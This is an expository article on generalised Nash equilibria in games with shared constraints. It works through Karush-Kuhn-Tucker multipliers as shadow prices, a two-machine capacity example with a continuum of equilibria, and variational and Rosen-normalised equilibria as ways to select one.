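# Games with shared constraints: generalised Nash equilibria and what Slater's condition guarantees

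## Background: games, constraints and shadow prices

Game theory studies decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. In non-cooperative games each participant acts alone, without coalitions, and the usual question is which combinations of choices are stable. A generalised Nash equilibrium problem is a non-cooperative game in which one player's choice also changes what the others are allowed to do. Households that charge their cars from the same transformer face this kind of problem, as do firms under a common cap on pollution. The survey *Generalized Nash Equilibrium Problems* (Facchinei and Kanzow, 2007) traces the idea to a 1952 paper by the economist Gérard Debreu and dates its spread beyond economics to the early 1990s. *A Hierarchical Variational Inequality Approach to Generalized Nash Equilibrium Seeking* (Tatarenko, Latafat and Bemporad, 2026) lists electricity markets,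 vehicle charging, traffic and communication networks among its present uses. In many of these the shared limit is physical, such as the rating of a power line.

Such problems draw on game theory for the concept of equilibrium and on constrained optimisation for the concept of a shadow price on a constraint. Slater's condition, which requires that some choice satisfy every constraint with room to spare, comes from constrained optimisation, and its guarantees in a game are easy to overstate.

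### Players, costs and equilibrium

In a game with N players, player i picks an action x_i from a local set A_i. An action is usually a continuous quantity, such as the kilowatts a household draws, or a list of such quantities, such as the kilowatts it draws in each hour. A profile x collects one action for every player, and x_-i stands for everyone's actions except player i's, so x can also be written (x_i, x_-i). Player i wants to minimise a cost J_i(x_i, x_-i), which may depend on the whole profile. Economists more often use payoffs, which players maximise, and a payoff is a cost with its sign reversed.

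Suppose for now that nobody's local set depends on anybody else. A profile x is then a Nash equilibrium if, for every player i,

J_i(x_i, x_-i) ≤ J_i(y_i, x_-i) for every y_i in A_i.

At a Nash equilibrium, no player can lower their own cost by changing only their own action. Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, gave the definition for games with finitely many actions, where players may choose among them at random; each player's strategy has to be "optimal against those of the others". Equivalently, every player's action is a best reply, meaning that it minimises that player's cost given the others' actions.

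The oldest example comes from Cournot's 1838 work on competing producers. Two firms sell the same good in amounts x_1 and x_2, each between 0 and 1/2, and the price is 1 − x_1 − x_2. If production is free, firm 1 earns x_1(1 − x_1 − x_2), so its cost in the sense above is J_1 = −x_1(1 − x_1 − x_2). For a fixed x_2, the slope of this cost in x_1 is 2x_1 + x_2 − 1, which is zero at firm 1's best reply, x_1 = (1 − x_2)/2. Firm 2's best reply has the same form, and both equations hold only at x_1 = x_2 = 1/3, where each firm earns 1/9. If both produced 1/4, each would earn more, 1/8, but this is not an equilibrium because the best reply to 1/4 is 3/8. At an equilibrium, no player can gain by changing its own choice alone, but all the players might gain by changing their choices together.

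### Convexity, and when an equilibrium exists

A set is convex if the straight segment between any two of its points stays inside it. In symbols, (1 − t)x + ty belongs to the set whenever x and y do and t lies between 0 and 1 (Bertsekas, 2010). The interval from 0 to 1 is convex, but the set containing only 0 and 1 is not, because 1/2 lies between them and outside the set.

A function f is convex if

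f((1 − t)x + ty) ≤ (1 − t)f(x) + t f(y)

for all such x, y and t, so that a chord drawn between two points of its graph never runs below the graph. The function (x − 1)² is convex and −x² is not. Two consequences matter for everything later. A differentiable convex function never dips below any of its tangents, so a point where the slope is zero is a minimum over the whole line and not just nearby. And if g is convex, the points with g(x) ≤ 0 form a convex set: when g(x) and g(y) are both at most 0, the right-hand side of the inequality is at most 0 too, and hence so is g anywhere on the segment between them.

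In a game, a player's cost can be convex in that player's own variable but not in all the players' variables jointly. For fixed x_2, the product x_1x_2 is linear in x_1 and therefore convex in x_1. It is not convex in the pair (x_1, x_2), because it equals −1 at (1, −1) and (−1, 1) but 0 at their midpoint. A firm's cost in the Cournot game contains this term, and it is convex in the firm's own output but not in the profile of outputs.

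Under the standard existence theorem, a Nash equilibrium exists if every local set is non-empty, compact (closed and bounded) and convex, and every cost is continuous in the profile and convex in the player's own action. *Strategically Robust Game Theory via Optimal Transport* (2025) uses the same conditions, stated for payoffs instead of costs, to define a "concave game", a class that the mathematician J. B. Rosen introduced in 1965. MIT OpenCourseWare's *14.122 Problem Set #3* includes as an exercise a slightly more general version of the theorem, called the Debreu–Fan–Glicksberg theorem.

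The proof uses each condition for a different purpose, and *Who Matters to Whom?* (2026), a paper on peer effects, works through it for its own model. Compactness and continuity ensure that a best reply exists; a player minimising −x over the whole number line has none. Convexity ensures that the best replies form a convex set. A fixed-point theorem then yields a profile in which every action is a best reply to the others. Nash's theorem can be proved in the same way, because the probabilities with which a player mixes finitely many actions form a compact convex set and the expected payoff is linear in them.

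### One decision-maker and one limit

Suppose a single decision-maker, with no other players involved, wants to minimise the cost (x − 1)² and may choose any number x up to 1/2. Optimisation texts write this limit as g(x) ≤ 0, where g(x) = x − 1/2. Without the limit, the best choice would be x = 1, where the cost is zero. Since the cost falls as x rises towards 1, the best choice within the limit is x = 1/2, where the cost is 1/4. The Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions lead to the same answer, and they also work for problems with many variables that cannot be solved by drawing a graph.

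At an optimum there are two possibilities. If x is below 1/2, small moves in both directions are open, so the slope of the cost, 2(x − 1), has to be zero. If x equals 1/2, only downward moves are open, and for none of them to help the slope must be zero or negative. Now write λ for whatever number brings the slope back to zero. In the first case λ is 0, and in the second it is 0 or more. Four lines cover both cases:

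- stationarity: 2(x − 1) + λ = 0
- feasibility: x − 1/2 ≤ 0
- non-negative multiplier: λ ≥ 0
- complementarity: λ(x − 1/2) = 0

The last line means that a constraint with room to spare has a multiplier of zero, so a positive multiplier implies that the constraint holds with equality, as the textbook appendix *Lagrange Duality* explains. If λ were 0, stationarity would give x = 1, which violates the constraint. So λ is positive, the constraint holds with equality at x = 1/2, and stationarity gives λ = 1.

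That 1 is a price. Suppose someone removes the limit and instead charges the decision-maker 1 for every unit of x above 1/2, with a refund at the same rate for every unit below. The total bill is

(x − 1)² + 1·(x − 1/2) = (x − 1/2)² + 1/4,

which is lowest at x = 1/2. At this price the decision-maker, free to pick any number, picks the one that the limit would have imposed. At a price of 1/2 the choice would be 3/4, over the limit, and at 3/2 it would be 1/4, with capacity left unused. The same line of algebra proves that 1/2 is optimal in the original problem: for any permitted x the charge is zero or negative, so (x − 1)² is at least as large as the total bill, which is never below 1/4.

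The multiplier also measures the saving per unit of extra room when the limit is relaxed slightly. If the limit moves from 1/2 to 1/2 + ε, the lowest cost becomes (1/2 − ε)² = 1/4 − ε + ε², so for small ε the saving is close to 1 per unit. With a limit of 0.51, the cost falls from 0.25 to 0.2401, so the decision-maker would pay at most 0.0099 for the extra hundredth. For a general limit b below 1, the multiplier is 2(1 − b). It shrinks to 0.2 at b = 0.9 and is zero from b = 1 onwards, where the limit no longer changes the choice. Economists call the multiplier a shadow price because nobody has to post or collect it.

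In *Nonlinear Programming*, the 1951 paper that made the conditions widely known, Kuhn and Tucker already interpreted the constraints as unused balances of raw commodities and the multipliers as the prices of those commodities. Karush's name was added to the conditions later. He had reached the same result in a 1939 master's thesis at the University of Chicago, as Cottle (2012) explains.

With several variables and several limits, the problem is to minimise f(x) subject to g_1(x) ≤ 0, …, g_m(x) ≤ 0. Each limit gets its own multiplier, and the slope becomes a gradient, written ∇, the list of slopes in every variable:

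- stationarity: ∇f(x) + λ_1∇g_1(x) + … + λ_m∇g_m(x) = 0
- feasibility: g_j(x) ≤ 0 for every j
- non-negative multipliers: λ_j ≥ 0 for every j
- complementarity: λ_j g_j(x) = 0 for every j

Simple bounds such as x ≥ 0 count as constraints in this list. If f and every g_j are convex, any x that satisfies the four lines for some choice of multipliers is optimal, by the argument just used for the bill.

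The converse can fail, because an optimum need not have multipliers. Osborne gives a small example in *Mathematical methods for economic theory*. Stated in terms of costs, the problem is to minimise −x subject to x² ≤ 0. Only x = 0 is permitted, so it is the optimum. But stationarity requires −1 + 2λx = 0, which at x = 0 becomes −1 = 0 for any λ. Both functions are convex and differentiable, so the failure comes from how the constraint describes the permitted set. Making the conditions necessary as well as sufficient requires a constraint qualification, Kuhn and Tucker's term for an assumption about the constraints that excludes such cases. Slater's condition is one. Osborne notes that linear constraints need no further assumption, so the earlier constraint x ≤ 1/2 did not need one. Tatarenko and colleagues point out that working with these conditions in games also requires a constraint qualification.

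### Two players and one shared limit

The smallest game that shows what a common limit does is one that Facchinei and Kanzow use to open their survey. Player 1 chooses a number x_1 and has cost (x_1 − 1)². Player 2 chooses a number x_2 and has cost (x_2 − 1/2)². Neither has any bounds of their own, so each local set is the whole number line. The two are subject to one shared constraint,

x_1 + x_2 ≤ 1,

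or g(x) = x_1 + x_2 − 1 ≤ 0 in the standard form. One may picture two machines on a supply line of capacity 1, the first of which runs best on 1 unit and the second on half a unit.

Each cost depends only on the player's own action, so without the shared constraint neither player would need to consider the other. Player 1 would choose 1 and player 2 would choose 1/2, so (1, 1/2) is the only Nash equilibrium of the game without that constraint. This equilibrium exists even though the local sets are unbounded; the conditions of the existence theorem are sufficient but not necessary. However, the two actions sum to 3/2, which is half a unit more than the line can carry.

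So at least one player has to take less than they would like, and the costs alone do not determine which. Player 1's constraint is x_1 ≤ 1 − x_2. It has the same form as the single decision-maker's limit x ≤ 1/2, except that the right-hand side now depends on player 2's choice.

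## How a shared limit changes the game

### Reply sets and the generalised Nash equilibrium

If player 2's machine draws 0.3 units from the line, player 1 may choose any number up to 0.7, but if it draws 0.6, player 1 may only go up to 0.4. Player i's reply set, written X_i(x_-i), contains every action in the local set A_i that, together with the other players' choices x_-i, satisfies all the constraints that apply to player i. For the two machines, X_1(x_2) consists of the numbers up to 1 − x_2, and X_2(x_1) of the numbers up to 1 − x_1.

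A profile x is a generalised Nash equilibrium if, for every player i, the action x_i lies in X_i(x_-i) and

J_i(x_i, x_-i) ≤ J_i(y_i, x_-i) for every y_i in X_i(x_-i).

The new definition differs from the old one only in replacing the local set with the reply set. In an ordinary game, the others' actions affect the cost of each of a player's actions, but not which actions are available. Here they affect both. The new definition is stricter because the profile has to satisfy the constraints, which rules out (1, 1/2) for the two machines. It is also more lenient, because it compares x_i with fewer alternatives.

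The Cournot firms show that this leniency can matter a good deal. Without a limit, both earn more at (1/4, 1/4) than at their equilibrium, but they cannot sustain those outputs because each would gain by producing more. Now suppose a regulator caps total output at 1/2 to limit pollution. If one firm produces 1/4, the other can produce at most 1/4. Its profit rises with output up to 3/8, so 1/4 is its best permitted choice. This holds for both firms, so (1/4, 1/4) is now a generalised Nash equilibrium.

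One may wonder whether such a profile should be called an equilibrium when some deviations fail only because they lead outside the joint feasible set X. Boufous, El-Azouzi and colleagues (2023) raise this question in *Constrained Correlated Equilibria* for games in which a common random signal recommends an action to each player. They answer it by extending the definition above to these games, so that a player has to consider only feasible deviations.

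### Shared and non-shared constraints

The limit x_1 + x_2 ≤ 1 is a shared constraint, a single inequality on the whole profile that applies to both players. Such constraints arise when players draw on a finite resource. If N users send traffic x_1, …, x_N over a link of capacity C, the constraint is x_1 + … + x_N − C ≤ 0. A treaty that caps total emissions imposes a constraint of the same form. Braouezec and Kiani (2021), in *Economic foundations of generalized games with shared constraint*, write the cap as e and the other countries' combined emissions as e_-i, so country i's reply set runs from 0 to e − e_-i.

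A cap c on average use, (x_1 + … + x_N)/N − c ≤ 0, is a cap of Nc on the total. One household may use more than c as long as others use less. If one of a thousand households uses an extra unit, the average rises by only a thousandth of a unit, yet once the average has reached c, no household may increase its use.

Krawczyk (2007) mentions transmission capacity in electricity grids and the bounded buffers of internet switches as further cases of shared constraints. In an earlier model of his, which Braouezec and Kiani summarise, pollution from three producers along a river reaches two monitoring stations. The maximum concentration at each station is a shared constraint. A producer's output counts towards each limit with a weight that depends on how dirty its process is and how much of the pollution decays on the way, so a unit of output from one producer may use up more of a limit than a unit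 from another.

A limit on one player's action alone, such as a national quota x_i ≤ E_i, is part of that player's local set, and a game with only such limits is an ordinary game. Pooling the quotas makes each country's limit depend on the other's emissions. With quotas of 3 and 2, the profile (2, 3) breaks the second country's quota but satisfies a pooled cap of 5. Braouezec and Kiani report that Tidball and Zaccour compared the two arrangements in a 2005 model of emissions and found that separate quotas may lead to the better equilibrium.

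A non-shared constraint restricts only one player, although it depends on the others' actions. Braouezec and Kiani call these individual constraints and give an example with two countries that both profit from burning more fossil fuel. Pollution drifts from country 1 to country 2 but not back. Suppose country 1 must keep x_1 ≤ 2 and country 2 must keep x_1 + x_2 ≤ 1. Country 1 burns 2, the most its own limit allows, which puts country 2 over its limit even if country 2 burns nothing. Country 2 therefore has no feasible reply, and the game has no generalised Nash equilibrium.

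When every constraint is shared, a player who starts from a feasible profile and moves within their own reply set cannot put anyone else in breach, because the whole profile stays inside X. If both limits apply to both countries, country 1 may burn at most what country 2 leaves of the single unit, and every division (a, 1 − a) with a between 0 and 1 is an equilibrium.

*Nash Equilibria in Games with Playerwise Concave Coupling Constraints* (Jordan and Kamgarpour, 2025) points out that the original version of the theory used non-shared constraints. Debreu had to assume that the other players' choices could never leave a player without a permitted action. Safety rules and thresholds easily violate that assumption, since a breach by a few players may leave the rest with no way to comply.

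### Solving the two-machine game

Each player's best reply follows from the one-person problem. Player 1 wants to get as close to 1 as the limit 1 − x_2 permits. If x_2 is zero or negative (the second machine feeds the line instead of drawing from it), the limit is at least 1 and player 1 chooses 1. Otherwise player 1 goes up to the limit. Player 2 wants 1/2 and has the limit 1 − x_1, which is out of the way as long as x_1 is at most 1/2. Writing B_i for player i's best reply,

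- B_1(x_2) = 1 if x_2 ≤ 0, and 1 − x_2 if x_2 ≥ 0
- B_2(x_1) = 1/2 if x_1 ≤ 1/2, and 1 − x_1 if x_1 ≥ 1/2

An equilibrium is a profile with x_1 = B_1(x_2) and x_2 = B_2(x_1). Suppose the two actions sum to less than 1. Then the limit does not constrain either player, so they must play (1, 1/2). But these actions sum to more than 1, which is a contradiction. Hence the players use the line fully in every equilibrium, which has the form (a, 1 − a).

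Player 1's best reply to 1 − a is a exactly when a ≤ 1, and player 2's best reply to a is 1 − a exactly when a ≥ 1/2. The generalised Nash equilibria are therefore exactly the points (a, 1 − a) with a from 1/2 to 1. The point (0.4, 0.6) is not an equilibrium, because player 2 is drawing more than the half unit that suits them best and would cut back, which the limit always allows.

The players rank these equilibria differently. Player 1's cost is (1 − a)² and player 2's is (a − 1/2)². At (1/2, 1/2) player 1's cost is 1/4 and player 2's is 0, while at (1, 0) player 1's is 0 and player 2's is 1/4. At (3/4, 1/4) each player's cost is 1/16. Moving along the range makes one player better off and the other worse off, so choosing an equilibrium means choosing how to distribute costs between the players, and the definition of equilibrium does not determine that choice.

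### Why the equilibria form a continuum

At (0.6, 0.4), player 1 wants another 0.4 units and player 2 another 0.1, but neither can have more because the other is using the remaining capacity. The same is true at (0.7, 0.3) and at every other profile strictly between the two ends of the range. A small transfer of capacity between the players therefore leads from one equilibrium to another, since both still want more and can't get it. In the Cournot game without a cap, the two best-reply lines have different slopes and cross at one point. Here both best replies follow the line x_1 + x_2 = 1 for part of their length and overlap along a segment.

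The segment grows as the limit tightens. If the line can carry C units, the same steps show that the only equilibrium is (1, 1/2) when C is at least 3/2. For a smaller C, the equilibria are the profiles with x_1 + x_2 = C and x_1 between C − 1/2 and 1. That range has width 3/2 − C, the amount by which the players' preferred total exceeds the capacity.

One can also see the effect by counting equations. Each player has a separate set of Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions, with a separate multiplier for the shared limit, λ_1 for player 1 and λ_2 for player 2. When the limit holds with equality, the equations are

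- from player 1: 2(x_1 − 1) + λ_1 = 0 and x_1 + x_2 = 1
- from player 2: 2(x_2 − 1/2) + λ_2 = 0 and x_1 + x_2 = 1

The shared limit appears twice in these four equations, so there are only three distinct equations for four unknowns, and one unknown stays free. Setting x_1 = a gives λ_1 = 2(1 − a) and λ_2 = 2a − 1. Both multipliers are non-negative exactly when a lies between 1/2 and 1.

Facchinei and Kanzow report a general result with the same cause for jointly convex games, in which all players share the constraints, X is convex and each cost is convex in the player's own action. Call a constraint active if it holds with equality. Suppose that, at an equilibrium, the gradients of the active constraints are linearly independent (none is a linear combination of the others) and every active constraint has a positive multiplier for each player. If at least one constraint is active for two players,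 there are other equilibria arbitrarily close to this one, so it is not isolated. In single-person optimisation, conditions like these usually help to ensure that a solution is isolated. Facchinei and Kanzow remark that it is hard to think of a better-behaved case for a game, but even here the repeated constraint prevents the equilibrium from being isolated. The result does not apply when the shared limit is slack, as it is for the machines when C exceeds 3/2.

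Having many equilibria makes the outcome of a game hard to predict. According to the survey, many economists hold that a model of this kind makes sense only if its equilibrium is unique. Some of the equilibria may also be very wasteful. Suppose two users divide one unit of a resource, which is worth 1 per unit to the first user and 1,000 per unit to the second, and both always want more. Giving everything to the first user is an equilibrium, since the second can take nothing without breaking the limit, but it yields only a thousandth of the achievable value. Replacing 1,000 with a larger number can make this fraction as small as we like. Kulkarni (2019), in *The Efficiency of Generalized Nash and Variational Equilibria*, studies resource games of this type and finds a worst-case efficiency of zero and a best case of one. We can therefore infer very little about how well a profile uses the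 resource from knowing that it is a generalised Nash equilibrium.

### Debreu's social equilibrium and the abstract economy

In *A social equilibrium existence theorem* (1952), Debreu describes a social system in which each agent picks an action from a range, but "the actions of all the other agents determine the subset" open to that agent. In equilibrium, every agent's action lies in its permitted subset, and no agent has an incentive to choose another action from that subset. Nash's equilibrium is the special case in which the subsets don't depend on the other agents' actions.

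Two years later, Arrow and Debreu (1954) used the theorem in *Existence of an Equilibrium for a Competitive Economy* to prove that a market economy can have prices at which supply meets demand. They called the underlying structure an abstract economy and presented it as a generalisation of a game. They needed the generalisation because of the consumer's budget. A household with an income of 10 can buy 5 units of a good at a price of 2, but only 2.5 units at a price of 4. The household does not set the price, and part of its income may come from the profits of firms that other people run, so its reply set depends on what everyone else does.

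Arrow and Debreu gave their abstract economy three types of participant. Consumers choose what to buy and what labour to supply, within their budgets. Firms choose production plans to maximise profit. A fictitious participant sets the prices, and its payoff is the total value, at those prices, of excess demand (demand minus supply). It gains by raising the price of anything in short supply and lowering the price of anything in surplus, as in the usual account of how markets adjust. An equilibrium of the abstract economy satisfies all the conditions of a competitive equilibrium.

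Only the consumers' reply sets vary in this construction, and each budget restricts one consumer, so the constraints are not shared. Arrow and Debreu were already concerned about empty reply sets. If a household owned part of a firm that chose a loss-making plan, its share of the loss could leave it unable to afford anything. They therefore counted negative dividends as zero. This makes no difference at an equilibrium, because a firm can always close down and avoid a loss. A 1965 paper by Rosen brought shared constraints to prominence, although Braouezec and Kiani observe that it does not use the term.

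### Is it a game?

Facchinei and Kanzow quote the economist Tatsuro Ichiishi's objection, from an influential 1983 book, that "an abstract economy is not a game". A player has to know the others' actions to know which actions are permitted, but the others face the same problem, so no one can choose first. Ichiishi called the construction a pseudo-game, useful only as a tool for proving existence theorems.

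Suppose the operators of the two machines choose at the same moment. Player 1 expects player 2 to draw 0.3 and chooses 0.7, while player 2 expects player 1 to draw 0.5 and chooses 0.5. The total is 1.2, which exceeds the shared limit. In an ordinary game, mistaken expectations still lead to an outcome, though a disappointing one, but here the rules do not specify what happens next. The line might trip, or a controller might cut one machine or both, and each possibility would make a different game.

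Attaching an infinite cost to every infeasible profile and letting the players choose freely from their local sets does not produce an equivalent ordinary game, because it adds Nash equilibria. *Generative Adversarial Equilibrium Solvers* (2023) makes this argument using the example of two people claiming shares of a cake. The argument is sound, although the paper's list of added equilibria wrongly includes profiles from which one player could retreat to a feasible share. Suppose that each machine can draw between 0 and 2 units and that both draw 2. Neither player can bring the total down to 1 alone, so neither can gain by moving, and (2, 2) is a Nash equilibrium of the penalised game. With a shared constraint, the penalised game keeps all the generalised Nash equilibria and adds exactly those infeasible profiles from which no single player can restore feasibility.

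Another approach is to let the players move in turn. *Convex-Concave Min-Max Stackelberg Games* (2021) repeats Ichiishi's objection but points out that if one player moves first, and only the second player's options depend on the first player's choice, the result is a true game, which economists call a Stackelberg game. If player 1 goes first, player 1 takes the whole unit and the outcome is (1, 0). If player 2 goes first, the outcome is (1/2, 1/2). Here, these outcomes are the two ends of the range of equilibria, so the order of play determines which one is reached. In general, however, a Stackelberg outcome need not be a generalised Nash equilibrium.

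Facchinei and Kanzow grant that one cannot picture players choosing simultaneously and just happening to satisfy the constraints, but they consider the objection too narrow. An equilibrium can describe a state of rest without describing how the players reached it. Once the machines have settled at 0.6 and 0.4, both operators can read the load on the line and see that no capacity is left. They do not have to guess their reply sets, because the actions that determine those sets are already in place. This answers Ichiishi's point about knowledge, but it does not explain why the machines settled at 0.6 and 0.4 rather than 0.7 and 0.3.

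Generalised Nash equilibria can also help in judging a policy. Facchinei and Kanzow present a model of the Kyoto Protocol's joint implementation scheme, under which a country can earn emission credits by paying for clean-up projects abroad. Each country has a target that depends only on its own emissions and investments. But the clean-up in any one country cannot exceed what that country emits, and since every participant may invest there, this limit depends on all their investments and is the same for all of them. Solving the model helps assess the scheme, whether or not governments actually choose their investments simultaneously and without knowing each other's choices.

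Engineers often use the equilibrium as a design rule. Facchinei and Kanzow describe broadband lines that run through the same telephone cable and interfere with one another. Each line divides its transmission power among many frequency bands, 256 in one common standard and 4,096 in another. The model treats each line as a player that minimises its total power while keeping its data rate above a required level. The rate falls when other lines transmit more strongly, so each line's constraint depends on the other lines' choices, but the constraint is not shared. "No one is really playing a game," they write. A single decision-maker computes the equilibrium because it is a desirable allocation, and then imposes it. Ichiishi's objection does not apply here, since the decision-maker sees all the actions at once.

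### Who enforces the limit

When the players are real and independent, something has to keep them inside X. Braouezec and Kiani distinguish between external and internal coercion. Under external coercion, an authority can fine players who break a law or regulation. Krawczyk likewise considers a regulator who uses taxes or charges to enforce a standard or quota. Under internal coercion, the players bind themselves by an agreement, such as an international treaty, and no outside body punishes a breach.

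A physical limit holds whatever the users intend, since a power line of capacity 1 will not carry 1.2 for long. For limits that people have made, it matters how the shared constraint came about. Braouezec and Kiani start from a game in which each player has a non-shared constraint, and then suppose that everyone agrees to respect everyone else's constraint as well. The agreement can only shrink the players' reply sets, but they prove that it removes no equilibria and may add new ones. An equilibrium of the original game satisfies all the constraints, so each player's action remains available after the agreement, and it is still a best reply because the player has gained no alternatives. *Characterizing and Computing the Set of Nash Equilibria via Vector Optimization* (2021) contains an independent proof.

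In Braouezec and Kiani's example of new equilibria, two players choose numbers between 0 and 1, and each wants their own number to be as low as possible. Player 1 alone must keep x_1 + x_2 − 1 ≤ 0, and player 2 alone must keep 1/2 − x_1 − x_2 ≤ 0. Player 1 can choose 0, so player 2 must choose 1/2, and (0, 1/2) is the only equilibrium. If both constraints bind both players, (1/2, 0) is also an equilibrium, because player 1 must now keep the sum at 1/2 or more and cannot go lower while player 2 chooses 0. Braouezec and Kiani mention only these two profiles, but the same reasoning applies to every (a, 1/2 − a) in between. Sharing the constraints therefore turns a unique equilibrium into a continuum and lets player 2 shift the burden onto player 1.

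An agreement can also create an equilibrium where there was none. In another of their examples, every player wants the lowest possible number and may choose anything from 1/2 to 1, provided that all the others choose at least 0.9. If anyone else goes lower, the player has no permitted action. One interpretation is a fiscal union whose members have promised a minimum tax rate. Without shared constraints, a player whose partners choose 0.9 cuts to 1/2 and leaves them with no permitted action, so no equilibrium exists. With shared constraints, nobody may go below 0.9, and the only equilibrium is for everyone to choose exactly 0.9.

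Braouezec and Kiani assume that the players have reached a binding agreement and do not model how they reach it or why they keep it. They identify the profiles that are stable among players who treat the limits as fixed. In the two-country example, (1/2, 1/2) is an equilibrium when the countries agree to share the constraints, but country 1 would profit from raising its fuel use from 1/2 to 2 if it could ignore its neighbour's limit without penalty.

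## Choosing among many equilibria

When a game has a continuum of equilibria, as the two-machine game does, the usual way to choose one is to require that the shared limit have the same shadow price for every player. Solving the whole game as a single variational inequality gives the same equilibrium.

### The pseudo-gradient and the variational inequality

Take a jointly convex game with differentiable costs, and write ∇_i for the gradient in player i's own action. Stacking every player's own gradient gives the pseudo-gradient,

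F(x) = (∇_1 J_1(x), …, ∇_N J_N(x)).

Each block comes from a different cost function, so F is in general not the gradient of any single function. For the two machines, F(x) = (2x_1 − 2, 2x_2 − 1), which equals (−0.8, −0.2) at (0.6, 0.4). Each player would lower its own cost by drawing more, and player 1's cost would fall four times as fast.

The variational inequality over X is the problem of finding a profile x in X such that

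F(x)·(y − x) ≥ 0 for every y in X,

where the dot means multiplying entry by entry and adding up. With a single player, this is the ordinary condition for a minimum of a convex function over a convex set, namely that no permitted move leads downhill. With several players, the sum contains one term for each player, the approximate effect of that player's own move on their own cost.

Every solution is a generalised Nash equilibrium. To see why, suppose that x is a solution and that player i considers switching to some y_i in the reply set X_i(x_-i). Because the constraints are shared, the new profile (y_i, x_-i) lies in X, so the inequality applies to it. Only player i's strategy has changed, so the inequality reduces to ∇_i J_i(x)·(y_i − x_i) ≥ 0. By convexity, player i's cost at (y_i, x_-i) is then at least J_i(x), so player i gains nothing by switching.

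The converse fails because the inequality also covers moves by several players at once. Transferring 0.1 units of capacity from player 2 to player 1 at (0.6, 0.4) makes the sum (−0.8)(0.1) + (−0.2)(−0.1) = −0.06, so this generalised Nash equilibrium does not solve the variational inequality. At a general equilibrium (a, 1 − a), transferring t units to player 1 makes the sum t(4a − 3), which is non-negative for both positive and negative t only if a = 3/4. At (3/4, 1/4) the pseudo-gradient is (−1/2, −1/2), and the sum for any y is (1 − y_1 − y_2)/2, which is never negative inside X. So (3/4, 1/4) is the only solution. Facchinei and Kanzow call a generalised Nash equilibrium that solves the variational inequality a variational equilibrium, and remark that "most" equilibria are lost in passing from the game to the inequality.

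### One price for everyone

As a increases across the equilibria (a, 1 − a), player 1's multiplier, 2(1 − a), falls and player 2's multiplier, 2a − 1, rises.

| Equilibrium | Player 1's multiplier | Player 2's multiplier | Player 1's cost | Player 2's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| (0.6, 0.4) | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| (0.75, 0.25) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 |
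| (0.9, 0.1) | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |

The multipliers agree only at a = 3/4, where both equal 1/2, and this is again the variational equilibrium. (The two costs are also equal there, but only because the two cost functions have the same curvature.)

The agreement holds for jointly convex games in general. The Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions of the variational inequality consist of feasibility, non-negative multipliers, complementarity and

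F(x) + λ_1∇g_1(x) + … + λ_m∇g_m(x) = 0,

with one multiplier for each shared constraint. The part of this equation that belongs to player i is exactly player i's own stationarity condition, with those same multipliers. Hence a solution of the variational inequality that has multipliers is a generalised Nash equilibrium at which all players can use the same ones. Conversely, an equilibrium at which all players have the same multipliers solves the variational inequality. The theorem presupposes that multipliers exist.

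When multipliers are equal, players face the same price per unit of the scarce resource, but not necessarily per unit of output. For example, in the river model with three producers and two monitoring stations, the variational equilibrium has outputs of about 21.14, 16.03 and 2.73 (Nabetani, Tseng and Fukushima, 2011, *Parametrized Variational Inequality Approaches to Generalized Nash Equilibrium Problems with Shared Constraints*). Pollution reaches the limit at only one station, so the other station's limit has a price of zero. Putting the outputs into the stationarity conditions gives all three producers a multiplier of about 0.574 for the limit that is reached. But a unit of output adds 3.25 to the reading at that station if it comes from the first producer, 1.25 from the second and 4.125 from the third, so the producers face charges of about 1.87, 0.72 and 2.37 per unit of output.

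### Replacing the limit with a price

For the single decision-maker, a charge equal to the multiplier led to the same choice as the limit. A charge equal to the common multiplier does the same for a whole game. If we replace the limit x_1 + x_2 ≤ 1 with a charge of 1/2 per unit for each player, player 1 minimises (x_1 − 1)² + x_1/2, whose slope 2(x_1 − 1) + 1/2 is zero at x_1 = 3/4. Player 2 minimises (x_2 − 1/2)² + x_2/2 and chooses x_2 = 1/4. Neither player's action now restricts the other's, so (3/4, 1/4) is an ordinary Nash equilibrium of the game with the charge. It is also the variational equilibrium of the game with the limit.

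At price p the players draw 1 − p/2 and 1/2 − p/2, for a total of 3/2 − p. At a price of 0.4 they overload the line by 0.1, and at 0.6 they leave 0.1 unused. In other games, a price can leave a player indifferent between many actions, as when a user values every unit at exactly the price. The variational equilibrium is then still a Nash equilibrium of the priced game, but it may not be the only one.

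Kulkarni shows that when each player's payoff depends only on their own share, the variational equilibrium is the same as the competitive equilibrium of economics, in which buyers and a seller take the price as given and the market clears. The players behave as if they were buying the line's capacity from a seller.

### Rosen's weights and uniqueness

Rosen (1965), in *Existence and Uniqueness of Equilibrium Points for Concave N-Person Games*, worked with a more general concept that lets the players' prices differ in fixed proportions. Give each player i a positive weight r_i. A normalised equilibrium for these weights is a generalised Nash equilibrium whose multipliers satisfy

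r_1λ_1 = r_2λ_2 = … = r_Nλ_N

for every shared constraint. (Here λ_i is player i's multiplier.) A player with weight 2 faces half the price of a player with weight 1. With equal weights the prices are equal too, and the normalised equilibrium is a variational equilibrium. The weights can also go into the variational inequality, by replacing each block ∇_i J_i of the pseudo-gradient with r_i∇_i J_i. Call the result F_r.

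For the two machines, the condition r_1·2(1 − a) = r_2(2a − 1) gives

a = (2r_1 + r_2)/(2r_1 + 2r_2).

As the weights vary, a takes every value strictly between 1/2 and 1, so choosing weights means choosing an equilibrium. The weights cannot produce the end points, because one multiplier is zero there and the other is not. Nabetani and colleagues show that with a single shared constraint, every equilibrium at which the constraint is slack or has a positive multiplier for each player is normalised for some weights. This can fail with two or more constraints, because the same weights must work for every constraint. One of their examples has two players, two shared constraints and infinitely many generalised Nash equilibria, only one of which is normalised for any weights at all.

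Rosen proved that a normalised equilibrium exists for every choice of weights, under assumptions that include Slater's condition. He also gave a condition for uniqueness, diagonal strict concavity. Altman, Hanawal and Sundaresan (2016), in *Generalising Diagonal Strict Concavity Property for Uniqueness of Nash Equilibrium*, restate it. In terms of costs, it requires that

(F_r(y) − F_r(x))·(y − x) > 0 for all distinct x and y in X.

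The condition implies uniqueness. If x and y both solve the weighted inequality, then F_r(x)·(y − x) ≥ 0 and F_r(y)·(x − y) ≥ 0. Adding the two gives (F_r(y) − F_r(x))·(y − x) ≤ 0, which contradicts the condition unless x = y.

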